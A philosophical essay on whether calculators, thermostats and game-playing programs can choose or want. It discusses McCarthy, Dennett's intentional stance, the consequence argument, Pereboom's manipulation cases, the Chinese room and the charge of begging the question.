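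A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. Unlike the calculator, it affects what it measures and keeps responding as the room changes. But it doesn't compute and compare how warm the room would be in half an hour with the heating on and with it off. If somebody connected its switch to a fan, it would run the fan for as long as the room stayed cold. McCarthy attributed beliefs to thermostats, but a thermostat fails his test for free will because it only follows two rules.

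A program for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can work quite differently. Suppose it plays X, and it is its turn in this position:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | X | X | empty |
| Middle | O | O | empty |
| Bottom | X | O | empty |

The program lists the three empty squares. It then puts an X in one of them on a copy of the board, tries each possible reply by O, and continues until the game is over. A win for X scores +1, a draw 0, and a loss -1. There are only five ways to finish this game. The program assumes that O will always make the reply that is worst for X, which gives each move its score:

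| Move for X | Best reply for O | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | None, since the game is over | X wins | +1 |
| Middle right | Top right | Draw | 0 |
| Bottom right | Middle right | O wins | -1 |

The program plays in the top right square because that move has the highest score. Its memory has also held boards for two moves that it never makes. These boards represent alternatives, and they affect what the program does, since it would have played one of those moves if that move had scored highest. Neither the calculator nor the thermostat represents an alternative to what it does, though each has more than one possible output.

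The program therefore chooses in the sense McCarthy and Drescher mean. Whether it wants to win is a separate question. If a programmer swapped the plus and minus signs, the same procedure would play to lose just as consistently.

### Getting the move from a table

Noughts and crosses has few enough positions that a programmer could store a move for each one in a table. Given the board above, a program with such a table would look up the position and play top right. It could play the same games as the program that looks ahead, but McCarthy says it would not have free will in his sense. Ken Thompson built chess programs that use such tables for endings with at most five pieces. For the full game the table would be impossibly large, and McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs have to compare alternatives.

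Two programs can differ in whether they choose even if they always make the same moves. People can follow a list too. Suppose a woman compares the train with the bus in January and resolves to take the train whenever it rains. When she takes it on a wet day in March without thinking about it, she is acting on a decision she has already made. Similarly, somebody had to work out which moves belong in the table, perhaps by running the look-ahead program on every position. The comparing took place then, and the table only stores the results. This resembles Dietrich's point that filling in a multiplication table requires a real multiplier.

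The difference is harder to detect in animals because we can't read their programs. McCarthy proposes an experiment in which an ape can push a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces down past six baffles, each of which deflects it left or right, and reaches either the ape or a rival. The ape can see how the baffles are set. With one baffle it might just learn a rule, but six baffles can be set in 64 ways. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it can follow the bounces in its head, since memorizing the first 32 wouldn't help with the rest. Success would be good evidence of prediction, but not proof, because an ape could conceivably find a shortcut that works for all 64.

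### Whether the program could have done otherwise

People usually think that someone who chose one thing could have chosen another. It isn't obvious that the program could have, because it would play top right every time it started from exactly the same board and memory.

*Free Will* (Watson, 1982) discusses a more generous reading of "could have done otherwise", on which a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. Similarly, the program would have played middle right if that move had received the highest score. But the calculator would have displayed 63 if somebody had pressed 9 instead of 8, and that hardly makes it a chooser. The program's case is a little better because only the scores would have had to differ, not the board.

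In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett (2010) argue that incompatibilism depends on confusions about possibility. One of their illustrations is a pair of chess programs that play each other repeatedly on the same computer. The games differ because the programs use pseudo-random numbers at some points in their calculations. But the computer produces exactly the same sequence every time it restarts, as they explain in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* The whole series of games is therefore as deterministic as a sum on a calculator.

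Suppose program A loses a chess game in which castling, a move that brings the king to safety, would have saved it. Could A have castled? We learn nothing new by replaying the game exactly, because A will fail to castle again. We learn more by changing something small, such as one of the pseudo-random numbers or the position of a pawn on the far side of the board. If A castles in most of these games, then it is able to castle in such positions, and its failure was something of a fluke. If program B has no procedure for castling, it won't castle in any of them. So there is a good sense in which A could have castled and B couldn't, even though both are deterministic.

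People often rely on this broader sense without noticing. The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote about missing a short putt in golf and believing that he could have holed it. He insisted he meant in precisely those conditions, but also said that further experiments might confirm his belief. Taylor and Dennett point out that any further putts would take place in slightly different conditions, so such putts could show that Austin was good at short putts, but not that he could have holed this one with everything exactly as it was.

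The outcome is also open, in a sense, while the program is still running. *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005), a chess club's blog post, quotes the computer scientist David McAllester as saying that when he has two options and hasn't decided yet, his situation seems no different from that of a chess program that hasn't finished its calculation. The program's move is already fixed, but the program doesn't yet contain the answer and can't get it without doing the calculation.

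### Considering options and having them open

An incompatibilist can accept this whole description of the program and still deny that it chooses. A list of three moves shows that the program considers three options, but it doesn't show that all three are open to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) observes that when people deliberate, they assume they can perform more than one action. The incompatibilist says this assumption is false if the past and the laws of nature rule out every action but one. On this view, the fact that A castles in slightly different games doesn't show that it could have castled in this one.

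McCall and Lowe (2005), in *Indeterminist Free Will*, describe what it would take for the options to be open. Their example is Jane, who weighs the pros and cons of a vacation in Colorado or Hawaii. In their account, the brain states that would lead to each trip both remain physically possible until she decides, and their probabilities change continuously as she gives more or less weight to different considerations. The noughts-and-crosses program is never in such a state, because its move is settled before it scores anything. Helen Steward thinks some kind of openness is necessary for acting at all, not only for choosing freely.

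*Determinism and Luck* claims that if determinism is true, deliberation must be as mechanical as the operation of an adding machine, and the person deliberating can't control it or contribute to it in any way. The claim about contributing seems too strong. Suppose that Jane's deliberation is deterministic and that she goes to Hawaii because she cares more about beaches than mountains. If she had cared more about mountains, she would have gone to Colorado, so what she cares about contributes a great deal. An incompatibilist would do better to object that Jane didn't ultimately determine what she cares about. But even if that objection shows that she wasn't free, she may still have made a decision.

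Drescher's comparison with the motor doesn't answer the incompatibilist. She accepts that some process took place in his simulated creature but denies that it was a choice, because she thinks a choice requires open alternatives. Exerting force and adding numbers plainly don't require them, and the comparison works only if choosing is like them in this respect, which is what she disputes. But she also needs a reason for her requirement. People may assume that their options are open when they deliberate, but they could be wrong about that and still be deliberating.

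John Locke imagines a man who willingly stays in a room with somebody he very much wants to talk to, not knowing that the door is locked. Suppose the man also considers leaving and decides to stay. He seems to have made a decision, even though he couldn't have left. The incompatibilist can reply that he was at least able to decide to leave, and would then have tried the door and found it locked. If determinism is true, he couldn't even have decided to leave. So the example shows that a person can decide without being able to carry out the alternative, but not that he can decide without being able to decide differently.

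However, openness alone can't be enough for a decision. On an empty board in noughts and crosses, all nine opening moves score 0, because good play by both sides always leads to a draw. Suppose one program breaks the tie with a pseudo-random number and another with a genuinely random event, such as the decay of an atom. Only the second program could really have made any of the nine moves. But nobody watching could tell the programs apart, and it is hard to believe that only the second decides where to play. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities or abilities.

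McCall and Lowe don't have to say that the atom makes the program a decider, because the probabilities in Jane's brain depend on her judgement. But a programmer could make the probability of each move depend on its score, so that good moves are likely and bad moves are unlikely but possible. This program would represent its alternatives and evaluate them, and they would all remain physically possible until the last moment. Anyone who denied that it decides would have to say what Jane's judging involves that the program's scoring doesn't, and the answer would have nothing to do with determinism.

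## Does comparing people with calculators beg the question?

People who argue about choice by comparing humans with calculators often accuse each other of begging the question. In philosophy, an argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that an opponent would have no reason to accept unless he already accepted the conclusion. In everyday speech, the phrase now tends to mean raising a question. The odd wording comes from a Latin translation of Aristotle's Greek. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (Fischer and Pendergraft, 2013) quotes Douglas Walton's explanation that one side in a dispute may ask the other to grant some premises, but begs the question if it asks for the point at issue as a gift instead of earning it by argument.

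### Disputed premises and begged questions

Suppose a woman selling a second-hand calculator wants to show that it works. She multiplies 57 by 68 on it and points out that the answer it displays, 3876, is right. When the buyer asks how she knows, she replies that the calculator is reliable. She has begged the question, because her only reason for trusting the answer is that the calculator works. If she had also done the multiplication on paper, she would have a reason that doesn't depend on the calculator. The buyer could still dispute her premise by suggesting that she had made a slip, but they could then check her working together.

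A premise can therefore be controversial without begging the question. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question*, a textbook chapter, tells students that they must use premises the other person accepts if they want to convince him. This is good advice about persuasion, but as a definition of the fallacy it would make any argument fallacious when a stubborn listener rejects a premise. An argument also isn't faulty just because its premises contain its conclusion, since in a sense this is true of any valid deduction. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm once responded to a charge of circularity by saying that he seemed to be accused of "affirming the antecedent", which is the valid step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q".

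Fischer and Pendergraft propose that an argument begs the question if the person who gives it has no reason to accept the premise apart from already accepting the conclusion. David Sanford observes in *Begging the Question* that we usually make the charge with the listener's beliefs in mind, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has developed a view of this kind. Frank Jackson connects the speaker's evidence with the listener's beliefs. On his account, evidence may support a premise only given certain other beliefs, and an argument begs the question if anyone who doubted its conclusion would not hold those beliefs.

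An argument about calculators may be fair to one listener and beg the question against another, because a compatibilist, an incompatibilist and someone who thinks calculators choose in a thin sense start from different beliefs.

### From the calculator to people

The best-known comparison goes like this:

1. A calculator is determined, and it does not choose.
2. People are determined.
3. So people do not choose.

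As it stands, the argument is no better than saying that calculators do not choose and people, like calculators, weigh less than a tonne, so people do not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to versions with billiard balls, wind-up toys and simple robots. Even if determinism gives people something in common with these objects, they may still differ in relevant ways, such as the objects' lack of minds.

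To rule out such differences, the argument needs the further premise that the calculator fails to choose *because* it is determined. A compatibilist can accept both of the original premises but will reject this one, saying that the calculator doesn't choose because it wants nothing, represents no options, and doesn't respond to reasons. Telling it that the sum on its display will ruin a friend's birthday doesn't change what it shows. We can't tell from the calculator which explanation is right, because it is determined and also lacks everything on the compatibilist's list. Someone who prefers to explain its failure by determinism only because determined things can't choose has begged the question.

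A modified calculator gives some evidence. Suppose an engineer makes a calculator add a random digit from 0 to 9 to every answer, with atomic decay as the source of randomness, as in the tie-breaking noughts-and-crosses program. Entering 2 + 3 now produces anything from 5 to 14, so this calculator is not deterministic. But it doesn't choose 11 when it shows 11. Something other than determinism must be enough to stop it from choosing, and presumably the same thing is enough to stop an ordinary calculator.

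This doesn't show that determinism is compatible with choice. Fitting wheels to a car that has no fuel won't make it move, but cars still need wheels. Similarly, determinism might rule out choice even though removing it isn't enough to produce choice. Few incompatibilists have thought that randomness alone is enough for choice, and many worry about it themselves, because an undetermined event in somebody's head seems no more under her control than a roulette wheel. Robert Kane answers that a person's reasons can cause her choice without determining it, whereas nothing like a reason causes the random digit.

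A more useful test would keep the machine deterministic but add the wants and grasp of reasons that the compatibilist thinks it lacks. But the two sides already disagree about whether the program that looks ahead in noughts and crosses chooses, and these additions wouldn't settle that disagreement. An incompatibilist who wants to avoid begging the question therefore needs support that doesn't come from machines.

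### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen offers such support in his consequence argument. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and events that took place before anyone was born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our actions, which follow from them, aren't up to us either.

Several philosophers, including Christopher Hill and Hilary Bok, have said that this argument begs the question too. Fischer and Pendergraft trace the complaint to the principle that a person can do something only if her doing it could follow from the actual past under the actual laws. Suppose Jane weighed Colorado against Hawaii and went to Hawaii. If her world is deterministic, no trip to Colorado could have followed from its past under its laws, so by this principle she couldn't have gone there. A compatibilist may well feel that granting the principle already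 settles the dispute.

Van Inwagen supports the argument partly with cases that don't involve determinism. Suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth will end if it does. Then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth will end. He generalised this into the rule that if people have no choice about one fact, and no choice about whether it leads to a second, they have no choice about the second.

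Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the original rule fails, using a fair coin that nobody tosses but somebody could have. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. The rule then implies that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither way, which is false, because somebody could toss it. Van Inwagen agreed and repaired his definition. He now counts people as having no choice about a fact only if there is nothing they can do such that, if they did it, the fact might not hold. If somebody tossed the coin, it might land heads, so the counterexample no longer works.

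Compatibilists and incompatibilists could both test the rule on a coin, which is good evidence that the rule isn't just incompatibilism in other words. But *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) argues that the examples which don't beg the question give the rule too little support.

Fischer and Pendergraft support the principle about ability with an example. On Monday, Sam saw a boy slip on ice and hurt himself badly. This upset Sam so much that he would go ice-skating on Tuesday only if the accident had never happened. So it may be true that if he decided to go skating, there would have been no accident. But it would be absurd for Sam to go skating for that reason. The principle explains why, since it implies that Sam can only add to the actual past, which includes the accident. André Gallois suggests instead that people who deliberate must hold fixed the reasons they actually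 have. Fischer and Pendergraft find this arbitrary, because if Sam really could bring about a day with no accident before it, he should take that into account.

A compatibilist can accept a simpler explanation. Sam wouldn't prevent the accident by going skating, because going skating wouldn't cause anything to happen on Monday. David Lewis makes a similar distinction in his reply to the consequence argument. If Jane had gone to Colorado, the past or the laws would have been slightly different, but it doesn't follow that she would have made them different. The compatibilist need only say that Jane was able to do something she wouldn't have done unless the past or the laws had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits that even this weaker ability is hard to believe in.

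Sam's case is therefore rather weak support, and Fischer and Pendergraft acknowledge that it concerns the past and not the laws of nature. But they are right that an independent reason doesn't have to be decisive. Someone who defends the consequence argument with examples about suns, coins and skaters has not merely assumed her conclusion, even if the argument is unsound.

### Manipulated murderers

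Derk Pereboom supports incompatibilism in a different way, by asking when we would hold somebody responsible. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him reason this way, and in the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every case he acts on his own desires, without compulsion, after thinking it over, so he seems to meet the conditions compatibilists usually set.

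Pereboom thinks that Plum is obviously not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. The argument doesn't beg the question, because someone who has never thought about determinism can judge that Plum isn't responsible for what neuroscientists make him do.

Compatibilists have replied in two ways. One is to find a relevant difference between the cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the directly manipulated Plum of the first case isn't even acting intentionally. The other, which philosophers call the hard line, is to accept that the cases are alike and deny that manipulation makes Plum unfree. Michael McKenna takes this line in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014). He admits that the opposite judgement is attractive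 but thinks we should resist it. If we have no reason to excuse the ordinary Plum, and the neuroscientists make no relevant difference, then we have no reason to excuse the manipulated one. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011), a thesis on the dispute, describes McKenna's aim as a stalemate. Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies fail, including those that rely on how deliberation looks to the person doing it.

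Alfred Mele's version of the argument makes the symmetry easier to see. A goddess who knows the whole state of a deterministic world creates a zygote designed to grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normal, rational and self-controlled, and he performs the action after careful thought. Bert is exactly like him, except that no goddess planned his life. Many people feel that Ernie isn't free, and if he and Bert don't differ in any relevant way, Bert isn't free either. But one could equally start with Bert, who seems free by every ordinary standard, and conclude that Ernie is free.

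The incompatibilist can't break this tie by mentioning the goddess, because her own argument requires that the goddess be irrelevant. If she says instead that Ernie is unfree because the causes of his action go back to things outside his control, she assumes what she wanted to prove. McKenna would make the same mistake if he claimed that every incompatibilist must accept that Bert is free. But his reply is a fair explanation of why the argument doesn't move him.

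Even if van Inwagen and Pereboom are both right, their arguments don't show that people don't choose. Pereboom's argument concerns responsibility, and in his story Plum does decide to kill White. Van Inwagen's consequence argument concerns whether people could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an incompatibilist may concede that determined people make choices, at least in the sense in which dogs and young children do, but she denies that they choose freely. Comparing people with a calculator doesn't help prove that they don't choose freely, because a calculator doesn't choose at all.

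### From people to the calculator

The comparison can also run in the other direction:

1. People are determined.
2. People choose.
3. So being determined does not rule out choosing.
4. So a calculator may choose too.

The first three lines are valid, but an incompatibilist won't grant both premises. She will reject the first if she believes in free choice and the second if she is convinced of determinism. In *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Cohen describes a similar complaint in the debate about responsibility. Some incompatibilists say it begs the question against them to assume that a person is responsible even when determinism prevents her from doing otherwise.

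A compatibilist may answer that she is more certain that people choose than she is of any philosophical theory. G. E. Moore argued this way against sceptics about the external world when he held up his hands and said that here were two hands. Fischer and Pendergraft don't think Moore begged the question, since he could see and feel his hands. But being certain that people choose supports only the second premise. The compatibilist also needs a reason to think they would still be choosing if determinism were true. She might point out that if physicists announced tomorrow that the world is deterministic, nobody would stop asking friends whether they had chosen a restaurant. This is some evidence about what we mean by "choose", although an incompatibilist could say that people would just need time to absorb the news.

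The last step has a separate problem. If "may choose" means only that determinism doesn't rule out choice, line 4 follows but tells us almost nothing about calculators. If it means that we have some reason to think calculators choose, line 4 doesn't follow.

Critics of compatibilism sometimes overlook differences between computing devices. In *A reader asks a question about free will*, the biologist Coyne (2013) published a challenge from a reader, Ben Goren, who argued that brains do nothing fundamentally different from other computing devices, so if people have free will, all such devices have it too. Coyne added that compatibilists would have to grant free will to some computers and perhaps to thermostats, or else draw an arbitrary line. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, if one computer is calculating the digits of pi, every computer must be. He thought free will required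 a program that has an aim, takes in information, compares options and acts on the result. He would credit an aircraft's autopilot with a rudimentary form of free will, but not a computer that only calculates pi.

A compatibilist who denies that calculators choose needs to explain what makes people different, but she doesn't beg the question by saying that there is a difference.

### Only a machine

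A third argument is about wanting:

1. A calculator is only a machine.
2. No mere machine can want anything.
3. So a calculator cannot want anything.

The argument depends on what "only" and "mere" mean. If calling something only a machine just means that people built it and that physical laws explain what it does, the first premise is true but the second is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that animals are machines made of flesh will say that some machines want food. If the phrase means that the thing has a mechanism and no mental states, the second premise is trivially true, but nobody could know the first without already knowing that calculators have no wants.

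The argument sounds convincing because it is easy to accept the first premise in one sense and the second in the other. Jackson's account of begging the question fits this argument well. The circuit board shows people how a calculator works, but this is good evidence that it wants nothing only if they already believe that mechanism excludes wanting.

A better argument would start from what wanting requires and show that a calculator lacks it. Galen Strawson could argue that desire requires experience and that we have no reason to think a calculator has any. This argument may be wrong, but we can at least discuss its premises separately, and it applies to anything that lacks experience, machine or not.

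### One standard for people and machines

Hauser says critics of machine thought beg the question if they apply a criterion to machines but not to people. The charge is strongest against a critic who says a calculator can't think because its construction determines what it can do, but who also believes that people's construction determines what they can do. Rapaport infers that if this is true of both, either both can think or neither can. If the critic's only reason for exempting people is that they aren't machines, she has assumed the difference she was trying to prove.

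The charge fails against a critic who uses one standard throughout and finds that people meet it. For example, an incompatibilist who believes in undetermined choices can say that people make them and calculators don't. Her claim about people may be false or hard to support, as Hauser thinks it is, but she applies the same standard to both. So does a critic who requires consciousness of everything that thinks and merely has better evidence of it in people.

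Besides requiring consistency, Hauser rejects any criterion of thinking that implies that people don't think, or that we couldn't tell whether they do. This is reasonable, because hardly anyone doubts that people think. But applying the same strategy to deciding would beg the question against Dietrich, who concludes that people don't make decisions either. A critic could consistently hold that deciding requires a will and that neither calculators nor people have one. To answer her, one would have to show that deciding doesn't require a will, not just reply that people obviously decide.

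### The man in the Chinese room

John Searle, on the opposite side, has made the charge of begging the question. He imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. But he understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

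Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the entire system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He adds that the defenders beg the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand.

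He is right about some versions of the reply. In the discussion on Coyne's site, Goren wrote that he saw no reason not to assume that understanding is how it feels from the inside to have all the right connections between symbols. Anyone who assumes this will naturally think the system understands. But Searle designed his example to test whether having the connections is enough, so the assumption can't be part of an answer to him.

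The systems reply is also useful in a more modest form, as the objection that Searle needs a further premise to get from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". No single gate in an adder can add 2 and 3, but it doesn't follow that the adder can't. Searle's charge of begging the question doesn't apply to this version, because someone can point out the gap in his argument without claiming that anything in the room understands Chinese.

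Memorising the rules answers the systems reply only if Searle must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Defenders of the reply can deny this by comparing the system to a person's digestive system, which can break down starch even if the person doesn't know how to. If Searle's only reason for the premise is that nothing in him besides himself could understand, he begs the question against them.

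### Who has to prove what

If someone says that a calculator only follows its circuits and wants nothing, a critic may object, "You have assumed that calculators do not want." The strength of this objection depends on how she was using the claim. If she mentioned it in a discussion of human choice, to people who agreed with her, she assumed something that nobody there disputed. If she was trying to convince a person who believes that thermostats and calculators have simple wants, and her whole argument was the word "only", the objection succeeds and she needs to give him a reason.

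The strength of her claim also matters. In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2010), William Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. He uses this against incompatibilists, who say that free will can't exist in a deterministic world. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022), however, argues that people who trust common sense, as Lycan does, may plausibly place the burden of proof on the compatibilist. Kadri Vihvelin thinks that incompatibilists have more to prove, but *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?* disputes her assessment.

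Lycan's principle seems sensible when applied to calculators. Someone who says that a calculator *cannot* want anything has a large burden of proof, because she has to rule out every account of wanting that a calculator could satisfy. She has less to prove if she says only that it *does not* want anything. But someone who says that it does want something also has a burden of proof, and he can't meet it by objecting to her assumptions, because her conclusion could be true even if she has begged the question.

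Suppose she argues that calculators don't want anything because a want disposes its owner to bring something about, and a calculator with a broken display doesn't try to get its answer across in some other way. If her opponent only repeats that she has assumed her conclusion, he is restating the disagreement. He would have to argue instead that a want can be so simple that its owner has only one way of pursuing it, or find something else the calculator is disposed to bring about.

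## When does it help to say that a calculator wants something?

People can defend saying that a calculator wants to give the right answer without first having a theory of wanting, because the description predicts what the calculator does. Anyone who relies on it will expect a 5 after entering 2 + 3, and will get one. Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on this kind of predictive success. But he also requires the description to predict more than we could easily have predicted without it, and that requirement is hard to meet with a calculator.

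### Three ways to predict a display

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances for predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, a player starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of her move through to the output. From the design stance, she ignores the machine's materials and assumes that each part will do its job. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. In chess, she does this by looking for the machine's best move.

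The stances suit different purposes. Someone repairing the computer needs the physical stance, because a breakdown can be predicted only from the machine's physics. A programmer improving it uses the design stance. Someone playing chess against it does best with the intentional stance, because the best chess programs were already so complex in 1971 that even their designers could hardly predict their moves from the program.

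In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) illustrates the design stance with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires physics.

Now take a cheap calculator that has room for eight digits and drops any that don't fit. It carries out each operation as soon as somebody presses the next operation key. From the intentional stance, the natural assumption is that it wants to show the right answer to whatever the user enters. The three stances then predict the following displays:

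| Keys | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 + 3 × 4 = | 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 ÷ 3 × 3 = | 0.9999999 | 0.9999999 | 1 | 0.9999999 |
| 2 + 3 = (dead battery) | Blank | 5 | 5 | Blank |

The physical stance is right every time, but tracing the currents for one sum would take far longer than doing the sum, so people use it only for cases like the last row. The design stance fails only when something stops the calculator from working as built. The intentional stance is right in one case, where the design stance is also right.

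We could save the intentional stance by changing the beliefs and wants we attribute to the calculator, but nobody would think of the new ones without first learning how it works. For example, we might say that it wants to take operations in the order they arrive and believes that eight digits are enough. Dennett expects the same with any creature that isn't very rational. The more lapses we have to allow for, the more cumbersome intentional prediction becomes, until we predict from the design stance instead.

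He also gives an arithmetic example in which wants do matter. He would bet good money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, because they can get the answer right and want to. He allows for a few who mishear, slip up or feel uncooperative. A mathematician who had taken a bribe to say thirty-four would also give a different answer, and we could predict it from what she wants. A calculator shows 35 whatever anyone offers it, so saying it wants something never helps us predict which answer it will show.

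### The lectern

If successful prediction were enough for something to have wants, far too many things would have them. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and want would stay put, so this description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move.

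Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance gave us no new predictive power. It does help us predict people and animals, because often no other method is practical. He therefore counts something as an intentional system only if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and abundantly, and he thinks being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

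Dennett is still fairly liberal about where the intentional stance can help. He says a gardener who expects late spring storms should plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him how he had worked out a way to protect a water pump, by thinking of lightning as always wanting to find the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett admits that some of these cases are only metaphors, or worse, but finds it interesting that the strategy works on them at all.

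A calculator falls somewhere between the lectern and the chess computer. It does far more than the lectern, and nobody knows all its answers in advance. But a person who knows only that it multiplies can predict that it will show 3876 for 57 × 68 by doing the multiplication herself. Adding that the calculator wants to multiply correctly doesn't change her prediction. To predict the moves of a good chess computer, she has to ask what would help it win, because she has no simpler method.

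### Patterns that physics leaves out

Dennett's answer about the lectern may seem to make wanting depend on who is watching. Someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting a warm room, while an engineer can understand it without doing so. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who understand people as completely as engineers understand thermostats, and who predict every human movement from physics without needing to suppose that anybody wants anything. It would be strange to conclude that people have wants only from the point of view of observers who can't predict human behavior any other way.

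Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what these movements have in common has overlooked something about the world, however good his predictions are. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

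"Real Patterns" (Dennett, 1991) made this idea more exact. A pattern in data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing all of it. By this standard, a calculator's behaviour contains a real pattern. There are about 10,000 trillion ways to pair two whole numbers of up to eight digits, so a list of what the calculator shows for each pair would be enormous, but the rule that it shows their sum, or an error if the sum is too long, fits on one line.

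But that rule describes addition without any reference to wants. The calculator would show a real pattern of wanting only if we could describe some of its behaviour more briefly by saying that it wants something.

### Giving a thermostat more to do

Dennett uses the thermostat as the simplest case worth considering. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. But he says even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. At most, we can say that it believes something is too much one way or the other and wants to correct it.

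He then imagines improving it. The new thermostat can detect whether people in the room are shivering, and it can be told how cold it is. It is also given some facts about geography, so if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually its states have practically only one sensible interpretation, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

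Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation begins. But the additions make the thermostat's beliefs specific, and its want for a warm room now also explains why it buys fuel, inspects the windows, and responds to shivering. Someone who knew only about the original switch could not have predicted any of this.

An ordinary calculator is as easy to switch to a new job as the ordinary thermostat. The same circuit adds prices, weights or votes, and nothing inside it differs from one job to the next. So even if we said that the calculator wanted something, it would be hard to say what it wanted.

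### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

John McCarthy's account of choice requires a machine to compare alternatives, but he was less strict about beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine believes or wants something. As *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (gigasquid, 2012) retells it, a thermostat has exactly three beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold, or OK. Its only goal is that the room should be OK.

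McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Saying that a machine wants something is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine is put together, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* argues that ascription is most straightforward for machines with a known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. Ascribing three beliefs to a thermostat may therefore be legitimate even though an engineer gains little from it.

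Describing a program as believing or wanting things can be useful even when we know the program completely. We may have the whole listing but be unable to observe the program's current state. Running a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would prove a general statement about what the program does. A programmer may also find a fault faster by asking which false belief the program has, and then looking for how it arose.

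Some of these reasons apply to a calculator. On many models, the display shows a 2 after somebody presses 2 and still shows it after she presses +. If she then hands the calculator to a friend and tells him that it wants another number, he learns something that the display doesn't show. Similarly, a repairer might say that the calculator thinks somebody pressed 8 when she pressed 3, and would then know to inspect the keyboard before the adder.

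These ascriptions are useful, but it is doubtful whether they are legitimate by McCarthy's own standard. If we hear that a cashier wants another number, we expect her to wait for it, ask for it, and perhaps look it up if nobody tells her. If a calculator "wants" another number, we learn only what will happen if somebody enters one. McCarthy says he won't try to answer critics who insist that a machine must also do something else before it can have any mental qualities. This objection adds no such requirement, because what the cashier does to get the number is much of what we learn about her when we hear that she wants it.

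McCarthy also suggests calling an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He thinks claims about what would have happened make sense within an approximate theory. Two ski instructors can agree that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing, and they can do so without imagining a whole alternative world. If our theory of the calculator treats the stored + as an intention, showing a 5 for 2 and 3 is a deliberate action, since a stored × would have produced a 6. But we could also predict the 6 with a theory that includes only registers and gates. McCarthy's definition explains what it would mean for the calculator to act deliberately, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer the theory with intentions.

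### One mechanism or many

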